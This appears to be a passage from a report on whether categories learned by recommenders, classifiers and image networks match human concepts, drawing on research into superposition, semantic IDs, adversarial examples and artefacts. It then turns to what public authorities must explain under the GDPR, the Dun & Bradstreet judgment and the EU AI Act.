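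Many neural networks fix their axes by applying a function to each internal unit separately. A common function replaces negative values with zero, so (2, −1) becomes (2, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (2.12, 0.71), which the function leaves unchanged. Rotating it back gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). Rotation therefore changes what such a network calculates, so each unit is a distinct part of the calculation.

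A fixed axis can still lack a human meaning, because training rewards only accurate prediction. Suppose grandparents often collect children from a nearby school and stop at the library on the way home. A non-negative model might then give both picture books and large-print romances high values on one axis. The axis would predict loans well, but a cataloguer would not shelve those books together. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that many recommenders learn from logs of identification numbers, which have no direct link to concepts. If an axis matches a concept, that is because people's behaviour happens to follow the concept.

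### How a classifier divides its inputs

In matrix factorisation, as in HAMLET, the model produces positions and somebody still has to draw the boundaries between categories, whereas a classifier draws them itself. We can treat each possible input as a point in a space with one dimension per input variable, and the classifier assigns every point to a class.

A hypothetical classifier for benefit claims has two inputs, the number of times the claimant amended the form (a) and the number of weeks since they last moved house (m). It calculates 3a − m − 2 and sends the claim for further checks if the result is above zero, so the line 3a − m = 2 separates the claims that are checked from those that are paid. A claimant who moved five weeks ago scores 5 with four amendments and is checked, but scores −4 with one amendment and is paid.

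A neural network combines many such cuts. If each unit replaces negative values with zero, each unit in the first layer adds one line and is active on only one side of it. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, and 10 lines into at most 56. With 30 inputs and 30 units, there can be more than a billion regions (2³⁰). Inside each region, a network with one such layer follows a single linear rule, and together these rules determine which parts of the space are labeled "pay" and which "check further".

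Claims in the same class need not have anything else in common. One may be there because of a recent move, another because of several amendments, and a third only because a boundary drawn for other claims happens to place it there. Training determines the boundaries near past examples. The boundaries also extend into regions with no examples, so a claim unlike any the authority has handled still gets a class, sometimes with a very high confidence score.

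A *decision tree*, which splits the data on one input at a time, produces regions defined by rules that people can read. It might select for checking any claim that has more than three amendments and was filed after 22:00 by someone who moved less than six weeks ago. An official could recite this rule to the claimant without either of them knowing what it has to do with entitlement, so the category would be nonintuitive in Selbst and Barocas's sense. A large network is more likely to produce inscrutable categories.

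### Several patterns in one latent

Even when a network's units are fixed, one unit may respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers call this *superposition*. It lets a model represent more patterns than it has dimensions, as long as few of them occur together.

Suppose a library model has only two dimensions but has to represent three patterns, which are borrowing gardening books, Polish novels and driving-test guides. It can give them three directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0) for gardening, (−0.5, 0.87) for Polish novels and (−0.5, −0.87) for driving tests. A later step checks for each pattern by taking the dot product of the reader's embedding with that pattern's direction and counting negative results as zero. Someone who borrows only gardening books has the embedding (1, 0), so the results are correctly 1, 0 and 0.

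A reader with both gardening books and Polish novels is at the sum of the two directions, (0.5, 0.87). The results are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both patterns look weaker than they are. For a reader with all three, the directions cancel to (0, 0), and the model can't recover any of the patterns. If hardly anyone borrows all three, this reduces accuracy only slightly, and training may well produce such an arrangement.

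The first number in this model is 1 for a gardener and −0.5 for either of the other two, so any single label for it would be wrong for somebody. In ordinary matrix factorisation, rotating the axes might line them up with traits that people recognise, but that cannot work here because there are three directions and only two axes. Sparse autoencoders try to solve this by rewriting an embedding with more latents than it had dimensions.

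Most research on superposition concerns language and image models, and Alfasi and colleagues describe its extension to recommenders as relatively unexplored. There is reason to expect superposition in a recommender with 20 dimensions and a large catalogue, since there are surely more than 20 patterns in what people buy, but this doesn't show that it occurs.

### Semantic IDs: learned codes for items

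Some recent recommenders explicitly put items into groups. A *generative recommender* works like a language model, except that it produces the code of the next item instead of the next word. Each code, or *semantic ID*, is a short sequence of numbers called tokens, and similar items are supposed to have similar codes.

A procedure called *quantisation* makes the codes. A text model turns an item's title and description into an embedding. The procedure finds the nearest point to this embedding in a fixed list, the *codebook*, and uses that point's number as the first token. It then subtracts the point from the embedding and compares the remainder, the *residual*, with a second codebook to get the second token, and so on.

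For example, suppose the first codebook contains the points (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the second contains (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0). A crime novel at (2.3, 0.9) is nearest to the first point of the first codebook, which leaves a residual of (0.3, −0.1). This residual is nearest to the first point of the second codebook, so the novel's code is 1-1. A cookbook at (0.3, 3.1) gets the code 2-1. The two books share their second token but are far apart, because that token only means a position slightly to the right of the point given by the first token.

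*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for a catalogue of billions of products. It has three codebooks of 8,192 points each, enough for about 550 billion codes. Even so, products often share a code, and in the paper's comparison there were only about 30% as many distinct codes as products.

Several choices behind these groups had little to do with what the products are. The researchers fitted the codebooks to the 25 million products with the highest sales value because this gave better search results than a random sample. A larger first codebook would have divided the catalogue more finely and gave somewhat more relevant results, but they rejected it because it made the service slower. At the planned load, 95% of requests finished within 50 milliseconds with the larger codebook, compared with 40.5 milliseconds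 with the smaller one. A shopper's results may therefore depend on where the group boundaries fell in a codebook chosen for speed.

In the four-token product codes of TIGER, an early and widely copied system, the later tokens have almost no meaning by themselves. Hadad, Roitman and Shapira (2026), in *Not All Branches Are Equal*, tested this using these codes for Amazon beauty products and measuring the similarity between the products' embeddings. Pairs picked without regard to their codes averaged about 0.55. Products with the same first token averaged 0.76, those with the same first two 0.87, and those with the same first three 0.92. But products that shared their last three tokens and differed in the first averaged only 0.58, against 0.57 for all pairs in that comparison.

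The digits in a semantic ID work like those in the Dewey Decimal Classification, where the final 5 in 595 (arthropods) has nothing to do with the final 5 in 635 (garden crops). But semantic IDs have no equivalent of Dewey's published schedule, which people wrote to explain the digits, so someone would have to work out what each branch means by looking at the products on it.

Those branches may not be stable enough to be worth the effort. In *Understanding Semantic IDs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of the parts in each product's text, for instance by moving the title from after the description to before it. The text model was hardly affected, and the reordered text still led back to the right product about 99% of the time. Yet on average 38.4% of the products received a different code, ranging from 14.0% to 73.5% depending on the method and the type of product.

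Wang, Li and colleagues also compared each product's neighbours before and after quantisation. They found that the codes preserved on average only 32.2% of the ten nearest, although the replacements were usually other nearby products. The broad groups are therefore fairly reliable, but the fine ones depend a good deal on the quantisation procedure. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* that the design of the codes also affected which neighbours survived. One design kept the largest share of the original neighbours on all four datasets, and another was generally best at keeping the closest ones in order. No design gave the best recommendations in every case.

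These studies compare the codes with similarity as measured by a model. Testing whether codes match human categories requires items that people have already classified, and medicine has many. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) examines codes for 4,491 diseases. The codes' first tokens sorted the diseases into 256 groups, which the paper compares with the 52 top-level groups of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD).

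When the codes came from disease names alone, all the diseases in 58 of the 256 groups belonged to a single ICD group. Two diseases with the same first token belonged to the same ICD group 57.6% of the time. When the researchers added each disease's place in the ICD to the text, these figures rose to 143 groups and 86.5%. So the codes matched the human classification well mainly when the text already included ICD information. Under a finer scheme with 264 categories, only 13 groups fell within a single category without the ICD information, and 44 did with it.

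Counts of pure groups can mislead, because small groups are easily pure and a group with one disease always is. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) describes a stricter measure for medical codes, adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. *GSID* (2025) applies the same measure to an online marketplace. Its codes improved on the best competing method by 3.09% for the marketplace's broadest categories but only 0.47% at the fourth level down. These are gains over other codes, so they don't show how closely GSID's codes match the marketplace's categories.

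Sometimes a mismatch comes from errors in the human records. *GSID* also gives the example of concert tickets that had different attributes in the marketplace's records because of operational errors, but that the learned code grouped together. Developers who want codes that people can read can build in human categories from the start, as in *HiD-VAE* (2025), where tags guide the training of each level. However, relying more on human categories makes the codes less representative of the categories the model would form on its own.

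### Burrell's three forms of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons a model can be opaque, which people often confuse. She argues that the reason determines whether a library or public authority could solve the problem by publishing everything about the model.

Burrell describes three forms of opacity. In the first, the owner keeps the model secret, to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. In the second, the model is open to inspection, but most people cannot read code. The third comes from a mismatch between how these models work, by optimising over very many dimensions at once, and how people reason and find meaning. *What's happening inside the black box?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), a summary of her paper, calls the three forms intentional, illiterate and intrinsic.

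The first two forms have remedies, at least in principle. Legislators can change secrecy laws or appoint auditors to inspect models for the public. Schools can teach programming, and specialist journalists can explain code to everyone else. None of these remedies helps with the third form. Suppose a vendor gave its complete matrix factorisation model to a librarian who was an excellent programmer. The code would be short and clear, but it would only show her how the model multiplies and adds numbers. Readers get different lists because of the 1.2 million learned numbers, and any rotation of those numbers would have worked equally well.

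Burrell's first case is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining why a figure is an 8 would probably mention two loops, one above the other. Burrell's visualisation shows that the network's internal units respond to patches of light and dark that do not correspond to parts such as loops, horizontal bars or diagonal strokes, so the network can identify a digit correctly without containing anything we would recognise as a reason.

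Her second case, a spam filter, is more troubling because the model is so simple. It treats an email as a bag of words, ignoring their order, and gives each word a weight. If the weights add up to a high enough total, it labels the email as spam. Anyone can print the list of weights, and the rule is linear, which Selbst and Barocas say makes a model easier to follow.

People recognise spam by its genre, such as the stranger with a fortune to move out of Nigeria or the fake warning from a bank, and they can say what the sender is after. The spam filter Burrell examines has no genres, and many of its heaviest weights belong to ordinary words such as "our", "click" and "visit", none of which is suspicious alone. She finds it tempting to explain the filter's handling of a Nigerian scam email with a story about the words that counted, but warns that this would impose human interpretation on a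 statistical process. In this report's terms, the story would be plausible but not faithful.

The third form is a matter of degree. The spam filter's rule is visible, and a patient person could add up the weights for one email, but nobody could do this for a large network. Philosophical Disquisitions also includes in this form the tangled code that large teams build up over years. That seems to be a different problem, since better engineering could untangle the code without making the learned numbers any easier to understand.

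The same summary's conclusion, that the only solution is to redesign systems so that they do not rely on opaque mechanisms, may be too pessimistic. Yelton found out what her stray cluster of theses was by opening the original files, without redesigning HAMLET. Publishing the code would not have helped her, because it contains nothing about bad scans.

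## Whether a category that people lack is real or an artefact

A general argument suggests that learned categories without a matching human concept should be common, and not just an oddity of handwritten digits or badly scanned theses:

1. Training keeps whatever patterns help a model predict.
2. Many predictive patterns are ones that people do not notice.
3. Therefore some learned categories are both useful and foreign to us, meaning that they match no human concept.

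A category that people lack may not reflect anything in the world. Suppose a system sends a benefit claim for checking because the claim belongs to a group that has no name. The caseworker needs to know whether the group reflects something about the claimants or is an *artefact*, a pattern that comes only from the model or from how the authority collected its data.

### Testing the premises

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defend the first premise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that training does not favour a tail or a pair of ears in a picture over any other pattern that predicts equally well.

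Taken literally, the claim is too strong. It is safer to say only that training selects patterns without regard to whether people know them. A model can only learn patterns that are present in its inputs, and the penalty in matrix factorisation removes weak ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, cite earlier work on how neural networks tend to learn the simplest features that are sufficient for the task. Models also keep some patterns that predict nothing outside the training data, such as the chance windows in the loan-time example.

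It is easier to show that people miss predictive patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) gives the example of animals with an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes. A bird with this extra type of cell may see a striking patch on a mate's plumage where most people see only dull feathers. The patch could help predict which birds find mates, although we cannot see it unaided.

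But people can sometimes see a pattern once they look for it. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people images that other researchers had designed to fool classifiers. The participants guessed which label a computer would give each image, and did better than chance on most of them.

With the weaker first premise, the conclusion no longer follows, because a model might do its job using only patterns familiar to people. We need evidence that actual models use unfamiliar ones. We also need to define "useful", since a category can fit all past data and still fail on new data.

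### Grue and the new riddle of induction

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word *grue* to show that the same observations can fit conflicting generalisations. Something is grue if it is green before a certain time, say the start of 2040, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far was green, and since it was examined before 2040, it was also grue. The evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but emeralds in 2041 will be green if the first is true and blue if the second is.

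Goodman's *new riddle of induction* is the question of why a green emerald examined today supports "all emeralds are green" but not "all emeralds are grue", where "grue" means green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. He called a category *projectible* if we can reasonably extend it from the cases we have seen to new ones. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not, but saying so doesn't explain the difference.

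Goodman argued that "grue" is not defective just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue before t or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards", so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a date.

Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. We prefer "green" because people have long used it to classify things and to justify their conclusions, while "grue" has no such history. Buckner finds this somewhat pessimistic, since the history could be an accident.

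A category that a model has just formed has no history of use, so entrenchment gives us no reason to project it, however well it fits the training data. This justifies caution but not rejecting the category, because every established concept was once new. Buckner also discusses the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought evolution had given us a sense of which things are alike because that sense helped our ancestors survive. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually replace it with whatever categories worked best in their theories.

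The loan-time example contains a case much like grue. Until the library moved story hour, "loans made between 16:10 and 16:50 on a Tuesday" and "loans made in the 40 minutes after story hour" were the same loans, so no number of old records could have shown which category to project. After the move, only the story-hour category still went with picture books. The day the timetable changed corresponds to t in the definition of grue, but this problem arose without anyone inventing a strange definition.

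### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether image classifiers use patterns that people cannot see. They worked with *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, although they look unchanged to a person. Buckner describes a well-known case in which a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after an invisible change.

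Many researchers regarded such errors as flaws in the models or as statistical flukes. Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that the models were responding to real patterns in the data. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is *robust* if it remains useful under the worst alteration δ that the researchers allow:

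E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose a faint texture averages 0.2 on the first measure, and an invisible alteration can lower its score by 0.5 on every image. Its worst-case average is then −0.3, so the texture is useful but not robust. If furriness averages 0.8 and the alteration can lower its score by only 0.1, furriness is robust.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, deer and trucks. The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training photograph, they chose a new class, altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled the altered image with the new class. To a person, the altered pictures looked mislabelled. For example, a clear picture of a cat might be labelled "deer". Finally, they trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs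 with correct labels.

With randomly chosen new classes, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time. With a fixed rule, which gave all cats the same wrong label, it was right 43.7% of the time. Ordinary training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. On a second collection, a restricted version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% with random classes, 64.4% with the fixed rule and 96.6% with ordinary training.

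The result is especially surprising under the fixed rule, because a classifier that learned from the visible content of these pictures would label real cats "deer" and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The actual classifier's correct answers therefore seem to depend on the alterations, which must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of deer.

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as a model relies on such features, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

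### Challenges to the 2019 reading

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, obtained a similar result without altering any images. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test photographs correctly, and had it label the 50,000 training photographs. He kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these photographs, with their wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly.

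Wallace argues that the wrong labels contained information about the trained model that produced them, and that the new network partly recovered this information. Ilyas and colleagues replied that only useful features could have produced this result. If the first network labelled a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green background, the second would learn to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. People can see a green background, so Wallace's experiment shows that a model can learn from wrong labels without any foreign patterns. This accounts less easily for the fixed-rule result, because the visible content in that experiment pointed to the wrong class.

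In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran showed that some alterations contain no useful pattern. He searched for alterations that would fool one network while ten others of the same design still classified the image correctly. These fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary alterations. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his images, the new classifier was right on 2.5% of ordinary photographs, because it had learned the visible content with the wrong names. Nakkiran calls such alterations *bugs* because they exploit a quirk of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

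Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Labels | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Correct | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Altered in the usual way | Random | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Altered in the usual way | Fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Altered to fool only one network | Random | not tested | 11.3% |
| Altered to fool only one network | Fixed rule | not tested | 7.8% |

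The original finding therefore holds up, but only for alterations that also affect other networks. The share of such alterations depends on how much each pixel can change. When Crawford and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 3 brightness steps out of 255, about 40% of the successful alterations had little effect on other networks of the same design. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% had little effect on them.

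A feature that helps several networks may still help only under some training methods. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built image collections that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They trained models on these in four ways, three of which used no labels. One of the three, for example, had models fill in missing parts of a picture. They measured how well each model's internal representation supported classification. On CIFAR-10, under the least favourable method, non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy achieved with ordinary images, while robust features gave 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning and not truly useful.

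This standard is demanding, because a pattern can be real but useful for only one purpose. For example, the time of a loan did predict picture books while story hour was on Tuesdays, even if it would have been no help with other tasks.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause, the overlap between patterns in superposition. Suppose the direction for "deer" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other patterns. If an alteration raises all 50 by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to "deer", which would normally be too little to matter. Together they add 0.5, which may be enough to change the answer.

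In small artificial networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made the networks easier to fool. Training the networks to resist alterations also reduced superposition. For a real image network they had only indirect evidence, because nobody has a way to control superposition there. They suggest that models learn from the relabelled images because the alterations activate mixtures of features that are useful on ordinary images. If so, a category that seems foreign to people may be a side effect of storing more features than the network has units.

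All these experiments used images, where a person can compare an altered picture with the original. Whether recommenders rely on similar patterns in loans can only be inferred. But the image results make it hard to dismiss every pattern that is foreign to people as noise, since some clearly help models classify new photographs.

### Buckner's distinction between real features and artefacts

A pattern can predict well without being a feature of the thing we are studying. Buckner argues that the debate overlooked artefacts because researchers considered only two possibilities, real signal and random noise. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, is a good clue to the position and brightness of the light source, but it is not present in the scene because the camera and the light produce it together.

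Buckner's other example comes from his time living in Germany, when sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day. Yet nobody would list the aura among the forest's features. The colours of the bird's plumage, by contrast, are there whether or not a person can see them.

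The garbled words in Yelton's stray cluster of theses resemble the lens flare because they predict that a thesis is old but aren't part of what its author wrote. Something similar could happen with benefit claims if one office scanned its forms badly and also happened to have refused many claims. A classifier might learn to treat smudged forms as suspicious, and it would predict that office's past decisions well. Claimants would then face extra checks because their forms were badly scanned.

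Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on our purpose. Buckner mentions the film director J. J. Abrams, who deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares. The garbled cluster is an artefact to a student looking for theses on orbital mechanics, but it is the category that staff need when deciding which theses to scan again.

### Telling them apart

Testing on new data is a good way to detect chance patterns but a much worse way to detect artefacts, because whatever caused the artefact can also affect the new data. For example, new photographs taken towards the sun will also have lens flare, and new forms from an office with a bad scanner will also be smudged.

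Changing the conditions is more informative. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured their altered images at random. Images altered in the usual way kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Those altered to fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct label. A public authority could similarly check whether a category still predicts valid reasons for refusal at another office, or after a change of form. But a category that fails such a test may still have been real under the earlier conditions. The link between Tuesday afternoons and picture books, for example, was real until story hour moved.

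Buckner also recommends *triangulation*, which sociologists use when they cannot fully trust any single method. They ask the same question in several ways and have more confidence in an answer that recurs. For a learned category, this means training models of different designs on the same data and checking whether the category reappears. Nakkiran's bugs fail this test, since a new network rarely responds to them. However, models can also agree because of a fault in their shared data. Most text models trained on Yelton's scans would probably group the garbled theses together. Researchers also need some idea of which design choices cause artefacts to know what to vary.

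The most convincing evidence comes from finding a cause and intervening on it. Medicine for Buckner's migraine would stop the aura without changing the forest. Cancelling story hour for a week would similarly test the Tuesday pattern. Buckner warns that always requiring such a test may be too strict, because some sciences work with patterns that hold in many situations but that nobody can manipulate.

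### Machine concepts and human concepts as overlapping sets

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim use a diagram from earlier work by Kim to show the mismatch between human and machine concepts. One circle, M, contains the concepts that machines have, and an overlapping circle, H, contains those that humans have. The diagram shows some concepts in both circles, some only in H and some only in M.

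Hewitt and colleagues take their example of a concept that only a machine has from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where its 37th move greatly surprised strong players. The researchers suggest that a general pattern lay behind the move and that people have yet to understand it, and they propose coining new words for such concepts.

The picture does not distinguish real features from artefacts. The machine-only part of M would contain both categories like the bird's plumage and categories like the lens flare, but only the first kind would make sense to teach people as knowledge about the world. Hewitt and colleagues also assume the difference between the circles rather than measuring it. They expect that even concepts in the overlap would differ on close inspection.

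Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer some evidence for this. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident, then estimated its dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary.

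A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Natural photographs of one class varied in about 10 significant ways, but the images an ordinary network assigned to one class varied in about 3,060. The network's "cat" category thus includes an enormous number of images that look like noise to us, even though the network labels most photographs of cats as we do.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. If someone added faint noise to every pixel of a cat photograph, people would still see a cat, so the images that people would call cats must also vary in far more than 10 ways. But nobody would call pure noise a cat, so the two categories do differ, most of all on inputs unlike the training data.

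### Whether better models converge on human concepts

Some people expect human and model concepts to converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues call this view "automatic convergence" and reject it. In a few years, language models have gone from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and code, which suggests that the overlap between the two sets of concepts has grown. If larger models and more data continue the trend, the remaining differences should disappear. According to a related idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, models trained on different kinds of data represent things in increasingly similar ways because all the data come from the same world.

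Some evidence supports part of this hypothesis. Recommenders can recover genres from records of behaviour alone. Crawford and colleagues cite findings that networks of the same design, trained from different random starting values, often learn very similar boundaries between classes. An input altered to fool one network also frequently fools another, which fits the hypothesis.

However, that last finding shows why agreement between models is not enough, because the networks agree about patterns that people cannot see. If the most predictive way to represent the world is not the human way, models could converge with one another but not with us.

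Broader training has not removed the mismatch either. Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP, a model trained on a vast collection of images paired with text. The set of images CLIP matched strongly to a phrase like "a photo of a bedroom" had about as many dimensions as the set for a meaningless string of letters. Across 18 other networks, the more robust ones, which were harder to fool with altered images, had categories with fewer dimensions. Images sampled from a network's category began to look right to people only in the most robust networks, and only for the classes with the fewest dimensions. CLIP dates from 2021, so this is weak evidence about the newest models. Still, the results suggest that robustness brings categories closer to human ones, and that more data may not be enough.

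Hewitt and colleagues go further, arguing that better models will probably widen the gap. While machines were catching up with people, they could improve by learning what people already knew, but a system that outperforms every expert may do so with concepts that no expert has. Their examples are AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Superhuman performance does not prove that a system has concepts that people lack. A chess program might win by applying familiar ideas while looking many more moves ahead than a person can. Human concepts can also change. Researchers have taught grandmasters some new ideas from a chess program, so the program and some people now share those ideas.

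Convergence may also depend on how narrow the categories are, since the learned disease codes matched broad medical groups better than narrow ones. A book recommender might likewise learn a category that matches its readers' concept of "crime novel" but rank two crime novels on a basis that none of those readers would recognise.

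## What a public authority must explain when a model classifies people

Even if a learned category is real, a public authority may have no right to act on it. Suppose a benefits office uses the decision tree described earlier, which selects claims with more than three amendments, a filing time after 22:00 and a house move in the previous six weeks. The office has tested this category on new claims and found that it predicts errors. Rosa, an invented claimant, meets all three conditions and asks why the office is checking her claim. She can understand the rule immediately, but whether it counts as a reason depends on the purpose of giving reasons.

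### Why an authority owes reasons

Many legal systems oblige public authorities to give reasons for their decisions, because an authority has only the powers that legislation gives it and a person claiming benefits, for example, can't take the claim to a competitor. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights places this duty on the EU's own institutions, and Dutch administrative law requires official decisions to rest on sound reasons. A shop may do anything that the law doesn't forbid, so it can recommend running shoes without saying why, and the customer can ignore the suggestion or go elsewhere. But data protection law also obliges private companies to explain some decisions.

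One purpose of giving reasons is to show that the authority acted lawfully, so the explanation has to connect a fact about Rosa with a condition in the legislation. For example, the office could tell her, "You have €9,000 in savings, and the limit is €7,000." Telling her "You amended your form four times and filed it late at night" would not show that the decision was lawful, because entitlement to a benefit does not depend on when someone files the form. Giving the category a name would not change this. If the office refused Rosa's claim only because she belonged to the category, the refusal would almost certainly be unlawful, however well the category predicted errors.

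Authorities more often use such a model to decide whom to check, and an official then looks for a legal ground. If the check turns up undeclared savings, the savings are the reason for refusing the claim, and the category only explains why the claimant was checked. This use is easier to justify, since the law often leaves officials some freedom to choose whom to check. But a check can be a serious burden, so the authority also needs to justify the selection.

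Reasons also let people contest a decision. Rosa needs to know which facts the office used and what difference they made, and a faithful description of the category gives her both. She can reply that she moved eight weeks ago, or that she kept amending the form because the website crashed. She will find it harder to argue that the category should not count against her at all, because the office can tell her only that the pattern held in past claims, not why it held. If the category could not be described, she could still correct her data, but she would not know which corrections mattered.

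If Rosa goes to court, the judges have to find out whether the stated reason produced the decision and whether it was good enough. They can appoint an expert and order the office to rerun the model with altered inputs, so a complicated category is less of an obstacle to them than to Rosa. They also need the version of the model that scored her claim and the results of any tests. Even a perfect reconstruction of the category would show only what the model did, so the judges would still have to decide whether the reason was good enough.

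Rosa needs even more information to judge whether the office treats people equally. A description of the rule lets her ask whether the office also checked other people who met the three conditions, but she can't tell from it whether the rule mainly affects, say, migrants or shift workers. That depends on who is in the category and how often the checks find nothing. The office has to supply those figures separately, whether or not discrimination law protects the group.

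### The GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a right to an explanation only for certain decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, legislation authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. When an organisation makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences.

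The word "solely" could exclude many official decisions, because a caseworker usually signs them, but the EU Court of Justice has read it broadly. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A risk score that caseworkers nearly always follow might count for the same reason, although *SCHUFA* concerned private contracts.

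Public authorities also tend to rely on the exception for decisions that legislation authorises. Article 22(3) expressly provides the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision under the exceptions for contracts and consent. When legislation authorises the decision, that legislation must lay down its own suitable safeguards. Rosa's right to contest may therefore depend more on national law than on the GDPR.

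The leading judgment on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment was made, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it disclosed to her indicated that her credit standing was very good.

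The Viennese court hearing the case appointed an expert, who listed what CK needed. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate. The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

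The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. In effect, the words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, the company also had to explain the difference. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, and that complexity does not relieve an organisation of its duty to explain.

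The judgment requires the basis of a decision to be intelligible, but not to sound sensible, so the office could arguably comply by telling Rosa about the amendments, the hour and the move. An inscrutable category is a greater problem, because a full account would be too long and a short one might be unfaithful. Ilyas and colleagues' doubt that an explanation can be both meaningful and faithful may apply here too. If so, the authority could not explain the model as the Court requires, and would have to use a different one.

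The Court said that for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to name or even describe the category. For example, the office could tell Rosa that it would not have selected her claim if she had filed it at 21:00.

A faithful statement about filing times would be true and easy to understand, but it might not help the person selected to contest the selection. In CK's case, the Court reasoned that people must be able to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it effectively. It did not have to decide whether such a statement counts as a reason when nobody knows why the filing time matters, because the data in that case were of a kind that people commonly associate, rightly or not, with creditworthiness.

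The judgment is clearer about what happens when a company wants to keep its model secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. The Court held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. This remedies Burrell's intentional opacity, but judges who have access to the model may still be unable to make sense of its categories.

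### Other rules on explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, that someone considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and that rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for public benefits. The decision need not be solely automated. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A city could not simply refer Rosa to its software supplier. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide by Agent Liability EU, explains that the duty falls on the organisation that used the system, not on the company that built it.

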